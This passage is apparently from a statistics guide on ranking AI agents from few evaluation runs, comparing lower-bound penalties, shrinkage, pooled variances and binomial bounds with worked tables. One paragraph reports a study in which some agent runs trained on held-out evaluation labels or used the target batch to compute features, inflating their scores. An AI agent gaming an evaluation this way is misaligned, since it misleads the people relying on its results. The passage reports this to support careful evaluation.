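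Even with coverage fixed, choosing the option with the most runs does better than the lower-bound rule when more than half the runs went to the best option. Its expected loss then falls exponentially as N grows. With a very large multiplier, the lower-bound rule also picks the option with the most runs, because the penalty outweighs any difference in means. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the multiplier achieves the best rate both when the best option gets two-thirds of the runs and when it gets a sixth. Choosing by run count makes sense only if someone gave more runs to options they had reason to think were good, which isn't the case when a team gives every agent five runs.

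*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two options, where each run has a standard deviation of 1. The better option has a true mean of 1 and all but one of the runs, while the other has a true mean of 0 and a single run. The textbook shows that ranking by mean loses at least 0.075 on average, however many runs the better option has. With very many runs, the average loss is 0.159, because the single run scores above 1 about 15.9% of the time and each wrong choice loses 1.

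The textbook's example assumes that the well-tested option is better. The last column below shows the results with the true means swapped. All figures assume a known standard deviation and a very large number of runs of the well-tested option.

| λ | Wrong choices if the well-tested option is better | Wrong choices if the once-tested option is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 50.0% |
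| 1.645 | 0.4% | 74.0% |

The penalty prevents most wrong choices of the once-tested option, but it adds many more errors in which that option is wrongly passed over. If the two options are equally likely to be better, ranking by mean is right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for the penalized ranking at λ = 1 and 63% at λ = 1.645. For the penalty to reduce total errors, the evaluator must already be at least 72% sure (at λ = 1) or 79% sure (at λ = 1.645) that the well-tested option is better. The penalty could also be justified if wrongly choosing the once-tested option does more harm than wrongly passing it over.

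### How a penalty can raise regret

*Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2024) argues most directly against the lower-bound rule. It takes a Bayesian view, treating the data as fixed and the true means as uncertain. A prior distribution describes what the evaluator believed about each true mean before the runs, and the posterior describes the belief afterward. Bayesian regret measures how far the chosen option may fall short of the best one under the posterior.

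Their counterexample has one option whose true mean the evaluator knows exactly, and several uncertain options with higher expected values. They set these values so that every option has the same lower bound, and break the tie in favour of the known one. Suppose the known option has a true mean of 0.50, and nine others each have an expected true mean of 0.60 with a posterior standard deviation of 0.10. At λ = 1, all ten lower bounds are 0.50. The best of the ten true means will be about 0.75 on average, so the expected loss is about 0.25 from choosing the known option and about 0.15 from choosing any of the others. The penalty lowers an option's score for all of its uncertainty, including the chance that it is much better than expected.

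The formal theorem uses a stricter measure, the level that regret stays below with a given probability, such as 90%. With ten options and 90% confidence, the paper's inequality implies that the lower bound is certain to do worse than ranking by the posterior mean once the multiplier exceeds about 2.3. The published lower-bound algorithm used for comparison would set the multiplier to 10.7 in this example. The theorem therefore proves less about the usual values of 1 to 2, but a simpler argument covers those. Expected regret is the expected true mean of the best option minus the expected true mean of the chosen one. The first term is the same whatever the evaluator chooses, so the option with the highest posterior mean always has the lowest expected regret. Any penalty that shifts the choice to an option with a lower posterior mean therefore increases expected regret.

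Petrik and colleagues also ran simulations on synthetic problems, in which ranking by posterior mean clearly beat the lower-bound algorithm. They tried other multipliers and found none for which the lower bound did better. The prior in these simulations was correct by construction, but people choosing between agents can't count on having a correct prior. Posterior means also already discount noisy scores, so the results support shrinkage over a lower bound but provide little support for raw averages.

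### Shrinkage

Shrinkage is the remedy that Smith and Winkler themselves proposed for the winner's curse. It needs two numbers from outside the runs: the average true mean of candidates of this kind, called the prior mean, and the standard deviation of their true means, written τ (tau). If both the prior and the errors are normal, the posterior mean is

mean − SE²/(SE² + τ²) · (mean − prior mean)

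Shrinkage barely changes an estimate whose standard error is small compared with τ, but moves it most of the way to the prior mean when the standard error is large compared with τ. If all agents have the same standard error and prior, shrinkage keeps them in the same order, as the lower-bound score does. Unlike the penalty, shrinkage raises scores that are below the prior mean.

In this example, the prior mean is 0.60, τ is 0.10 and the standard deviation between single runs is 0.15. Candidate A scored 0.45 on its only run, and candidate B averaged 0.48 over ten runs.

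| | A, one run | B, ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.450 | 0.480 |
| Standard error | 0.150 | 0.047 |
| Lower-bound score, λ = 1 | 0.300 | 0.433 |
| Share of the distance to the prior mean removed | 69% | 18% |
| Shrunken mean | 0.554 | 0.502 |

B scores higher on both the mean and the lower bound, but A scores higher under shrinkage. A's single poor run is weak evidence that it is worse than most candidates, while B's ten runs make it fairly clear that B is. If the prior is right, there is a 71% probability that A has the higher true mean. An untested candidate from the same pool would rank above both, at 0.60.

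Most selections are among candidates that scored well, and for these, shrinkage and the lower bound usually agree. Suppose A had scored 0.75 in its single run and B had averaged 0.72 over ten runs. Ranking by mean would choose A. Shrinkage would choose B, by 0.698 to 0.646, and so would the lower bound at λ = 1, by 0.673 to 0.600.

The usual penalties normally subtract more than the shrinkage correction, so they are too large when the aim is to estimate each candidate's true mean accurately. For a candidate whose score is a distance d above the prior mean, the shrinkage correction is SE·d/(SE² + τ²) standard errors. This is largest when SE equals τ, where it is d/(2τ). The correction for a score one τ above the prior mean is therefore at most half a standard error, and a penalty of 1.645 standard errors is too large for any score less than about 3.3τ above the prior mean.

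Shrinkage works well only if its prior is accurate. In the example, lowering the prior mean from 0.60 to below about 0.50 reverses the choice between A and B. An evaluator can estimate the prior from earlier versions of the agent, but if a new candidate uses a much stronger model, those versions predict its performance poorly and shrinkage will lower its score too much. A separate prior for candidates with the new model would fix this, though at first there will be little data to set it. The lower-bound score needs no prior, which is its main practical advantage.

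A cautious evaluator can also subtract a penalty from the shrunken mean, using the posterior standard deviation in place of the standard error. The posterior standard deviations are 0.083 for A and 0.043 for B. A stays ahead until λ reaches about 1.28, so a preference for safety can still switch the choice to B, but only if it is fairly strong.

### Uncertainty about the mean and variation between runs

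When each candidate has its own standard deviation, the lower-bound score contains a hidden preference for consistent candidates. Suppose one agent has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.30 between runs, and another has a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Using the reversal condition with λ = 1.645, the second ranks first as long as

0.04 < 1.645 · (0.30 − 0.05)/√n

which holds up to n = 105. The first agent takes the lead only at about 106 runs. The table assumes that the sample means and standard deviations stay the same as runs accumulate. Its last column again treats the scores as the only evidence.

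| Runs of each | Lower bound, variable agent | Lower bound, steady agent | Chance that the variable agent has the higher true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.479 | 0.623 | 62% |
| 25 | 0.601 | 0.644 | 74% |
| 100 | 0.651 | 0.652 | 91% |
| 400 | 0.675 | 0.656 | 99.6% |

After 100 runs, the evidence is about ten to one that the variable agent has the higher average, but the lower-bound score still ranks the steady agent first.

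Some people would welcome that result. An agent that handles customer refunds may do more damage in its worst runs than it makes up for in its best, and its owner might gladly give up 0.04 of average score for steadiness. But the lower-bound score penalizes variation less as the number of runs grows, and an owner has no reason to dislike variation less because the evaluator ran more tests. After n runs, the penalty is λ/√n standard deviations. At λ = 1.645, that is 0.74 of a standard deviation after five runs, 0.16 after a hundred and 0.016 after ten thousand.

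Someone who values consistency should penalise the standard deviation itself and rank by

mean − c·s

where c states how much average score they would give up for each unit of standard deviation. In the example the steady agent wins whenever c is above 0.16, regardless of n.

Chernozhukov and colleagues draw the same distinction when they compare their rule with portfolio selection in finance. An investor who penalises variance dislikes swings in the returns themselves, whereas their rule penalises the standard error, which measures how imprecisely the data determine the average return. With equal run counts, the two penalties can produce the same ranking, since λ·s/√n is then a fixed multiple of s. But more runs shrink only the penalty on the standard error, so the two penalties have different implications for further testing.

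### Which rule serves which goal

Ranking agents by posterior mean and choosing the top one gives the highest expected score. Ranking by raw mean gives the same order when the candidates have equal standard errors and a common prior. If switching to a new agent is a burden, the evaluator can express that burden in score points and subtract it from the challenger's posterior mean. The deduction is the same for a well-tested challenger and a barely tested one, since shrinkage has already discounted their scores.

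A team that mainly wants to limit bad promotions should apply the lower bound to the difference between challenger and incumbent. The table shows how often a challenger passes, assuming normal errors and a known standard error.

| Challenger's true advantage, in standard errors of the difference | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (worse) | 16% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 0 (equal) | 50% | 16% | 5% |
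| 1 | 84% | 50% | 26% |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | 64% |

At λ = 1.645, the test rejects about three-quarters of the challengers that are better by one standard error. That is reasonable if a bad promotion could break something customers rely on. In an automated search where each promotion is easy to undo, it mostly slows progress.

An evaluator who wants a safe floor under the chosen agent's true mean should pick the agent with the highest lower bound. Petrik and colleagues show that this is the best choice for that goal when the posterior is normal, though they reject the same rule for minimising regret. Without a prior, λ has to account for the fact that the chosen agent was selected from several candidates. Chernozhukov and colleagues set λ so that all the candidates' lower bounds hold at once with the stated confidence, which guarantees that the winner's bound holds with at least that confidence.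 At 95% confidence, λ is 2.57 for ten independent candidates and 2.80 for twenty. The floor applies to the agent's average over many runs, so a single run can fall well below it.

How long the choice will last also matters. Sentenac and colleagues study a learner that starts with fixed data, then keeps choosing options and observing the results. Over a short period, the pessimistic rule is suitable because it does well compared with the mix of options that produced the data, which often reflects current practice. An optimistic rule may spend that whole period on a single untried option. Over a long period, the optimistic rule does better because it tests the uncertain options, while the pessimistic rule can keep passing over a good candidate that started with too few runs.

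## What goes wrong with only three or five runs each?

To compute the lower-bound score, the evaluator estimates the standard error from the same few runs as the mean. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls three to five runs per task common practice for benchmarks with random elements. So few runs give only a rough estimate of how much a candidate's scores vary. As a result, the lower-bound score falls below the true mean less often than its multiplier suggests, and it ranks equally variable candidates less accurately than the plain mean does. The calculations below assume independent runs with roughly normal scores.

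### How badly a few runs measure variability

With three runs, the sample standard deviation s is less than half the true standard deviation σ 22% of the time, and more than one and a half times σ 11% of the time. Two candidates with the same σ can therefore have very different values of s. The chance that the larger s is more than r times the smaller is 2/(1 + r²), which is about 12% for r = 4.

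| Runs of each | One s more than twice the other | One s more than four times the other |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 31% |
| 3 | 40% | 12% |
| 5 | 21% | 2% |
| 10 | 5% | under 0.1% |

In the *Accelerate Bench* scores, DeepSeek-V4-Pro overtook DeepSeek-V4-Flash at λ = 1.645 because its s was 1.21 and Flash's was 1.89. The s values of two equally variable agents would differ by at least that ratio 58% of the time. Having so few runs can also reverse a real difference in variability. If one candidate's σ is twice the other's, it will have the smaller s 20% of the time with three runs each, and 10% of the time with five.

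On average, s is also too small. Dividing by n − 1 makes s² correct on average, but taking the square root pulls large values down more than small ones. The average value of s is c4·σ, where

c4 = √(2/(n − 1)) · Γ(n/2) / Γ((n − 1)/2)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For three runs c4 is 0.886, for five it is 0.940, and for ten it is 0.973.

### Coverage below 95%

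If the sample standard deviation s happens to be small, the penalty is small too, and a sample mean that is even modestly too high puts the lower bound above the true mean. William Gosset, writing as "Student", worked out the consequences in 1908. His paper *The Probable Error of a Mean* warns that with few experiments the sample standard deviation is "itself subject to an increasing error", and that conclusions relying on it can become misleading.

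Gosset replaced the normal distribution with one that allows for the error in s. The overshoot divided by the estimated standard error follows Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information about the variance, which is n − 1 for n runs of one candidate. The multipliers in the last column come from Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution*.

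| Runs | Real coverage at λ = 1.645 | Multiplier for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 6.31 |
| 3 | 88% | 2.92 |
| 4 | 90% | 2.35 |
| 5 | 91% | 2.13 |
| 10 | 93% | 1.83 |

With three runs, a bound that should be too high 5% of the time is too high 12% of the time. The gap is smaller at λ = 1, where the bound should be too high 16% of the time but is too high 21% of the time with three runs and 19% with five.

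For a single candidate, the t multiplier gives a lower bound with exactly 95% coverage if the scores are normal and the evaluator picked the candidate before seeing them. If the evaluator instead picks the candidate with the highest lower bound, coverage is worse, because a candidate can rank first through a lucky mean, an s that is small by chance, or both.

### The penalty makes the ranking noisier

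If candidates are equally variable and have the same number of runs, a penalty based on their true standard deviation would be the same for each and would not change their ranking. But s is estimated separately for each candidate, so their penalties differ by chance, which can reorder them.

For normal scores the sample mean and s are independent, so their variances add. The mean has variance σ²/n. The variance of s is its average square minus the square of its average, σ² − c4²·σ². Multiplying that by λ²/n gives the variance of the penalty, so the variance of the lower-bound score is

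(σ²/n) · (1 + λ²(1 − c4²))

The second term in the brackets is the noise that the penalty adds, as a share of the mean's own variance.

| Runs of each | Added at λ = 1 | Added at λ = 1.645 | Added with the t multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 98% | 1,449% |
| 3 | 21% | 58% | 183% |
| 5 | 12% | 32% | 53% |
| 10 | 5% | 15% | 18% |

At λ = 1.645, a lower-bound score from three runs is as noisy as a plain mean from 1.9 runs. For five runs the equivalent is 3.8, and for ten it is 8.7. The penalty therefore adds as much noise as dropping a little over one run per candidate, which matters much more with three runs than with ten.

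The t multiplier corrects coverage but makes the ranking worse, because it also enlarges the random differences between the penalties. With the t multiplier for three runs, Pro's lead over Flash grows from 0.25 points to 0.75 on the same data.

The next table shows how often each rule picks the worse of two equally variable candidates when their true means are half a standard deviation apart.

| Runs of each | Mean ranking | λ = 1.645 | t multiplier |
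|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 31% | 36% |
| 5 | 21% | 25% | 26% |
| 10 | 13% | 15% | 15% |

Changing λ can't fix this. Bahadur (1950), in *On a Problem in the Theory of k Populations*, proved that with equal samples and a common variance, no impartial rule does better than picking the highest sample mean. An impartial rule is one that ignores the candidates' labels. The result holds for any set of true means and covers regret as well as the choice itself. Ranking by a lower bound is impartial when run counts are equal, so under these conditions it can at best match ranking by the mean. Bahadur adds that the customary t and F tests are "not relevant to the problem" of choosing, though they remain useful for deciding whether a difference is real.

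### Fifty-two runs of each agent

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how often small comparisons of real agents go wrong. Each agent received working code for a model that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and tried to improve it. The researchers scored the result on a million flights the agent never saw. They used AUC, which measures how often the model rates a late flight as more likely to be delayed than a punctual one. They tested three agents on each of two language models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

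Among runs that obeyed the task's rules, the averages of the six agent-model pairings spanned 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation between runs of a single pairing (0.0107). With three runs from each of two agents on the same model, the agent with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws, depending on the comparison.

Those are the error rates when ranking by the mean. If the agents in each pair are equally variable, the variance formula implies that a penalty with λ = 1.645 would raise them to about 32–45%, and the t multiplier to about 36–46%.

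An earlier part of the study tested six agents three times each on six models. On four of the models, the gap between the best and worst agents' averages was 1.0 to 1.3 times the typical gap between one agent's best and worst runs. Six identical agents would have produced a ratio of about 0.9 from noise alone.

The researchers estimated that a reliable comparison needs 16·s²/Δ² runs per agent, where Δ is the gap between the two agents, using a rounded version of the sample-size formula in the first section. For the widest gap between two agents on the same model, this came to 39 runs per agent on one model, 66 on another and 113 on a third. Bjarnason and colleagues needed only 9 runs for a two-point gain, but each of their scores was an average over 500 tasks. The range of 39 to 113 applies to the gaps observed in this study. A team planning its own comparison should set Δ to the smallest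 difference that would change its decision.

The study covers one task, so the numbers may not carry over to others. They also vary with the data used for that task. When the researchers rescored the same programs on flights from the following year, the spread between the six averages fell to 0.0021 but the typical standard deviation fell only to 0.0060, which would make the agents even harder to tell apart.

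Three runs were more useful for picking a program than for ranking agents. Taking the best rule-abiding program from three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081 over a single attempt. A lucky run helps here because the team keeps the program it produced. Scoring a program on a million flights adds an error of only about 0.0005, so the highest-scoring program is usually the best one. The winner's curse is therefore small, and a lower bound has little to correct.

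The highest scores had to be checked separately for rule violations. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Five trained on labelled data meant only for evaluation, and the other five computed features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. Removing all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

Runs that broke the rules also changed which agent looked best. On the model GLM-5.3 Flash, the agent Hermes averaged 0.7427 over all its runs, ahead of OpenCode at 0.7417. Counting only rule-abiding runs, OpenCode led 0.7400 to 0.7379. Five of Hermes's 52 runs had broken the rules, so a random sample of three would include at least one of them about 27% of the time. A penalty can discount such a run, but it would equally discount an honest breakthrough with the same score. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend checking every run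 against the rules before comparing scores.

### Equal runs and a pooled standard deviation

The simplest remedy is to give every candidate the same number of runs, which Bahadur's theorem requires. Gupta and Miescke (1986) show in *On the Problem of Finding the Largest Normal Mean under Heteroscedasticity* that, with three or more candidates, picking the highest mean has the best possible worst-case error rate only if all the means are equally precise. When the true means are close and the best candidate has the most precise estimate, picking the highest mean does worse than picking at random. For example, if three candidates are nearly equal and the best one's estimate is almost exact, it comes first only when both of the other estimates fall below their true means. This happens one time in four, whereas a random pick is right one time in three.

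A lower bound is not obviously the right fix for that. Gupta and Miescke also derive the rule that picks the candidate most likely to be the best, assuming no prior knowledge of the true means. When the sample means are close together, that rule favours the candidate with the *least* precise mean, since it has the greatest chance of being far above the others. Equal run counts avoid having to choose between this rule and a lower bound, which corrects in the opposite direction.

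The second remedy is to pool the standard deviation across candidates, as described earlier for candidates with a single run. Five candidates with three runs each give a pooled estimate with ten degrees of freedom. Its typical error is about 22% of σ, compared with 46% for one candidate alone, and the multiplier for 95% coverage falls from 2.92 to 1.81. If every candidate has the same number of runs, the pooled penalty is the same for all of them, so ranking by the lower bound gives the same order as ranking by the mean.

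Pooling assumes that the pairings have similar variability, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's data support this for their six pairings, whose standard deviations ranged only from 0.0096 to 0.0125. The scatter among the six is about 10% of their average, roughly what chance would produce with about 50 runs each if all six had the same true standard deviation. With only three runs each, there would have been a 56% chance that the largest measured standard deviation was more than four times the smallest.

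When the assumption fails, the pooled bound is too high for variable candidates and too low for steady ones. Suppose one candidate in five has twice the standard deviation of the rest. The pooled standard deviation will then be about 1.26 times that of the steady four. Even with enough runs to estimate the pooled figure exactly, a bound at λ = 1.645 would cover the variable candidate's true mean only 85% of the time.

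### Shrinking the variances towards the pool

An evaluator who suspects real differences in variability can compromise between separate and pooled estimates. The standard method comes from genetics, where a laboratory may measure the activity of thousands of genes with only a handful of repeats. Smyth (2004), in *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression*, replaces each gene's variance with a weighted average:

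shrunken variance = (d₀·s₀² + d·s²) / (d₀ + d)

Here s² is the variance estimated from the gene's own data, d is its degrees of freedom, and s₀² is a typical variance for all the genes. The weight d₀ is larger when the true variances are more similar. Each gene keeps its own estimate if d₀ is zero, and all of them use s₀² if it is infinite.

For *Accelerate Bench*, s₀² is the pooled variance of 4.93, and d₀ is set to 4 for illustration. Each agent has d = 2. The standard deviation rises from 1.89 to 2.12 for Flash and from 1.21 to 1.94 for Pro. At λ = 1.645, Flash leads again, with a lower bound of 18.70 to Pro's 18.47. Pro would overtake it only at a λ of about 4.

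Smyth ranked genes by t-statistic in data from zebrafish with a mutation in the gene BMP2, using four measurements per gene. One gene had changed only half as much as BMP2, but its t-statistic was 39, compared with 24 for BMP2, because its four measurements happened to agree closely. Shrinkage prevents this kind of error. It lowered that gene's t-statistic to 12, and BMP2 moved to first place with 21.

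Smyth also simulated 15,000 genes, 300 of which had changed, with the same degrees of freedom as five runs of one candidate. The table shows each method's area under the ROC curve, the chance that it ranks a changed gene above an unchanged one.

| True variances | Ranking by average change | Ordinary t-statistic | t-statistic with shrunken variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 0.771 | 0.750 | 0.771 |
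| Somewhat different | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.759 |
| Very different | 0.688 | 0.748 | 0.753 |

Using separate variances therefore makes the ranking worse when the true variances are similar and better when they are very different, while shrinkage does well in all three cases. The simulated data fit Smyth's model exactly, which favours shrinkage. Real data also provide some support. In a hundred comparisons of brain tissue from two mouse strains, with four samples of each, *Improved moderation for gene-wise variance estimation in RNA-Seq* found that shrunken variances ranked genes better than ordinary ones at low false-positive rates. Many laboratories use the method through a software package that Ritchie, Phipson and colleagues (2015) describe in *limma powers differential expression analyses for RNA-sequencing and microarray studies*.

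Finding changed genes differs somewhat from choosing the best agent, and a t-statistic divides by the standard error, whereas the lower-bound score subtracts a multiple of it. For teams choosing agents, the larger obstacle is estimating d₀. Smyth could estimate it from thousands of genes, but three or five candidates with three runs each provide almost no information about how much their true variances differ. A team with a long record of repeated runs, such as the 26 sets that Tian and colleagues collected, has a better basis for the estimate. Without such a record, a pooled value is the safer default unless the team has a specific reason to expect one candidate to be more erratic.

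### Ranking by the mean and testing the promotion

The last remedy is to rank candidates by their means and replace the incumbent only if a lower bound on the winner's advantage over it is above zero. Noise in s can then delay a replacement, but it can't change how the challengers are ranked.

In another precedent from genetics, Shi, Jones and colleagues (2008), in *The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity*, examined measurements of the same two RNA samples at different laboratories, with five repeats of each sample. When they ranked genes by average change between the samples, the top lists from two laboratories shared nearly 90% of their genes on most measuring platforms, even for lists of only 20. When they ranked genes by the P-value from a t-test, lists of up to 100 genes shared only 20% to 40%.

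Agreement between laboratories does not prove that a list is right, and most genes on the P-value lists had really changed. In simulations with smaller changes and noisier repeats, ranking by average change alone produced many false positives, but adding a P-value cutoff removed most of them. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend ranking by size of change and using a loose P-value cutoff as a filter.

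For agents, the filter can be strict or loose depending on how much harm a bad promotion would do, but with three runs a strict filter blocks most real improvements. Suppose there are five candidates, including the incumbent, with three runs each and a pooled standard deviation. At 95% confidence, a challenger chosen in advance must beat the incumbent by about 1.5 standard deviations to pass. The larger model in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study beat the smaller one by 0.87 standard deviations. A challenger with that advantage would pass about a quarter of the time with three runs each, and about 60% of the time with ten.

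## What does the penalty do to pass-or-fail results?

Many agent tasks have only two outcomes: the tests pass or they don't, the refund goes through or it doesn't. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a candidate's mean is its pass rate, p̂, and the standard error simplifies to

√( p̂(1 − p̂) / (n − 1) )

A candidate with nine passes in ten runs has a standard error of 0.10, so its lower-bound score at λ = 1.645 is about 0.74. A candidate with three passes in three runs has a standard error of zero, so it keeps its full score of 1.00 and ranks first despite having fewer runs. But an agent that succeeds only 70% of the time would pass three runs in a row 34% of the time.

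The t multiplier can't fix this, because 2.92 times zero is zero. Resampling the runs doesn't help either, since every resample of three passes is three passes. Coverage is worst for good agents. If an agent's true pass rate is 0.8, five runs all pass 33% of the time, and the resulting lower bound of 1.00 is too high. At a true rate of 0.9, this happens 59% of the time, although the bound is meant to be too high only 5% of the time.

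### A success that lowers the score

The formula puts candidates with low pass rates in the wrong order, even when they have equal numbers of runs. With five runs each and λ = 1.645, a candidate with no passes scores 0, which ranks it above a candidate with one pass (−0.13) or two passes (−0.003).

A single pass among failures is the "one lucky run" of the second section, with a base score of 0 and a jump of 1. Its lower-bound score is (1 − λ)/n, which is negative for any λ above 1, however many runs there are. More generally, c passes (with c at least 1) rank below none whenever

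c < λ²n / (n − 1 + λ²)

At λ = 1.645, an agent with two passes in five or more runs ranks below one with no passes. At λ = 2, an agent with three passes in ten runs does too.

Setting negative scores to zero only turns the reversal into a tie. This fault matters most on hard tasks, where a single success may be the first sign that any version can complete the task. Once at least half the runs pass, each further pass raises the score, so the score ranks versions correctly in that range.

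### Three bounds for passes and failures

Better bounds come from working out how low the true pass rate, p, could be and still plausibly produce the observed passes.

The Wilson bound changes where the standard error comes from. The plain formula estimates it from the observed rate, which fails when that rate is 0 or 1. Wilson's method uses the standard error that a true rate of p would imply, √(p(1 − p)/n), and finds the p that lies exactly λ of these standard errors below the observed rate:

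p̂ − p = λ · √( p(1 − p)/n )

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, and its lower solution is the bound:

[ p̂ + λ²/(2n) − λ · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + λ²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + λ²/n)

For a perfect record this reduces to n/(n + λ²). Three passes in three give 3/5.71, or about 0.53.

The Clopper–Pearson bound, often called exact, does not use the normal approximation. It is the pass rate p at which the chance of c or more passes in n runs is 5%. If all n runs pass, that chance is pⁿ, so the bound is the nth root of 0.05, which is 0.37 for three runs. If nine of ten runs pass, the chance is 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰, which equals 5% at p = 0.606.

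The third bound is Bayesian and starts from a uniform prior, which treats every true pass rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After the runs, the posterior is a Beta(1 + passes, 1 + failures) distribution. The score is its 5% quantile, the value that the true rate exceeds with 95% probability. This always equals the exact bound for a record with one extra pass. For example, three passes in three runs score 0.47, which is the exact bound for four in four.

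| Record | Plain formula | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | 5% Beta quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.000 | 0.526 | 0.368 | 0.473 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.000 | 0.649 | 0.549 | 0.607 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.736 | 0.652 | 0.606 | 0.636 |

All three replacements put nine in ten first, though Wilson does so by only 0.003 over five in five.

Anyone computing these bounds with standard software should check whether it returns a two-sided interval. For nine passes in ten runs, the lower end of a two-sided 95% Wilson interval is 0.596, using λ = 1.96. The one-sided 95% bound is the lower end of a two-sided 90% interval.

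### Which bound to use

The plain formula's coverage is poor, and it also varies erratically with the number of observations. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculate that when the true rate is 0.5, the plain two-sided 95% interval contains it 95.1% of the time with 17 observations but only 91.9% with 40. They call the exact interval "wastefully conservative". For 40 or fewer observations, they recommend the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian and uses a Beta(½, ½) prior.

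Tests of language models gave similar results. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3 to 100 questions each. Plain and resampled intervals contained the true rate too rarely. Even at 100 questions, the plain 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and uniform-prior Beta intervals did well at every size. They drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Beta method assumes, which favours that method, but it generally still did no worse than the plain interval when they used other distributions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals were best for small pass-or-fail evaluations.

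These comparisons use two-sided intervals, where an error at one end can offset an error at the other. Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, checked lower bounds separately, with 30 observations. Wilson's lower bound was too high too often when the true rate was low, and too cautious when it was high. The first problem is large with five runs. If the true rate is just under 0.046, a single pass is enough to put Wilson's bound above it, which happens about 21% of the time. The exact bound is too high at most 5% of the time. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals for this reason, and someone publishing a guaranteed minimum pass rate for an agent might use them too.

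A few runs are too few for any valid lower bound to show that an agent is very good. Passing five runs out of five supports an exact bound of at most 0.549. An agent needs 29 passes in a row to reach a bound of 0.90 and 59 to reach 0.95.

With hundreds of observations, the choice of interval hardly matters. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the plain interval runs from 0.843 to 0.917 and the Wilson interval from 0.838 to 0.912.

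### With equal runs, the order is the order of the means

When the number of runs is fixed, each additional pass makes low values of the true pass rate less plausible, so all three bounds rise. The table shows this for five runs.

| Passes in five | Plain formula | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | 5% Beta quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| 1 | −0.129 | 0.046 | 0.010 | 0.063 |
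| 2 | −0.003 | 0.143 | 0.076 | 0.153 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.272 | 0.189 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.471 | 0.435 | 0.343 | 0.418 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.649 | 0.549 | 0.607 |

A team that gives every candidate five runs can therefore count passes and skip the bounds, unless it wants to report a cautious figure. The bounds also can't break ties, since two candidates with four passes in five get identical scores.

For pass-or-fail results, the Wilson bound changes the ranking by average only when run counts differ. Miller's *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* recommends it for shopping sites, where ranking by average puts an item with two positive ratings out of two above one with 100 out of 101. At λ = 1.645, the plain penalty keeps that order, scoring the items 1.00 and 0.97. The Wilson bound reverses it, with scores of 0.42 and 0.96.

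The choice of bound may matter less than whether a team uses one. Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues (2025), in *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing*, tried Wilson, Jeffreys and exact intervals at three confidence levels on records of agents playing more than a thousand games, and found nearly the same regret in every case. However, their method uses the interval to decide which agent to run next and picks the final agent by its mean, so this is only indirect evidence about ranking by the bound.

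### Choosing the quantile and the prior

When two agents are close, the settings can decide which one wins. The quantile plays the same role as λ, with 5% corresponding to λ = 1.645, about 16% to λ = 1, and the median to no penalty. With a uniform prior, an agent that passes nine of ten runs beats one that passes five of five at the 5% quantile, but the second agent is ahead at any quantile above about 13%. Under the same prior, the probability that the second agent has the higher true pass rate is 60%.

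A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior acts like *a* extra passes and *b* extra failures, so the uniform prior adds one of each and the Jeffreys prior adds half of each. Switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior is enough to reverse the ranking in the example. Under the Jeffreys prior, the 5% quantile is 0.694 for five passes in five runs and 0.669 for nine in ten.

A team with a record of earlier versions can use a more informative prior. If those versions averaged a pass rate of 0.3 and the team gives that history the weight of ten runs, the prior is Beta(3, 7). The posterior means are then 0.46 for three passes in three runs, 0.53 for five in five and 0.60 for nine in ten. This is shrinkage applied to pass-or-fail results, and like other shrinkage it works well only if the prior is accurate. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior so that the benchmark results alone determine the error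 bars. With three real runs, though, the uniform prior's two imaginary runs still make up two-fifths of the total.

### Pooling passes over tasks of unequal difficulty

Teams often add up passes over a set of tasks and put the total into one of these formulas. All three assume every run has the same chance of passing, which is false when some tasks are easier than others.

If the tasks are fixed and each gets the same number of runs, pooling overstates the noise between repeats. The variance of a single pass-or-fail run is p(1 − p), and its average over tasks equals the pooled variance minus the variance of the pass rates across tasks. For example, if an agent runs ten tasks five times each, and passes half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the pooled rate is 0.5 and the pooled standard error is 0.071, but the true standard error is 0.042.

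Liu and Kott correct for this with an effective sample size, which is the number of runs with the same chance of passing that would give the same standard error. Here it is 0.25/0.0018, or about 139, compared with the actual 50 runs. For an observed rate of 0.5, using 139 in Wilson's formula raises the lower bound from 0.387 to 0.431.

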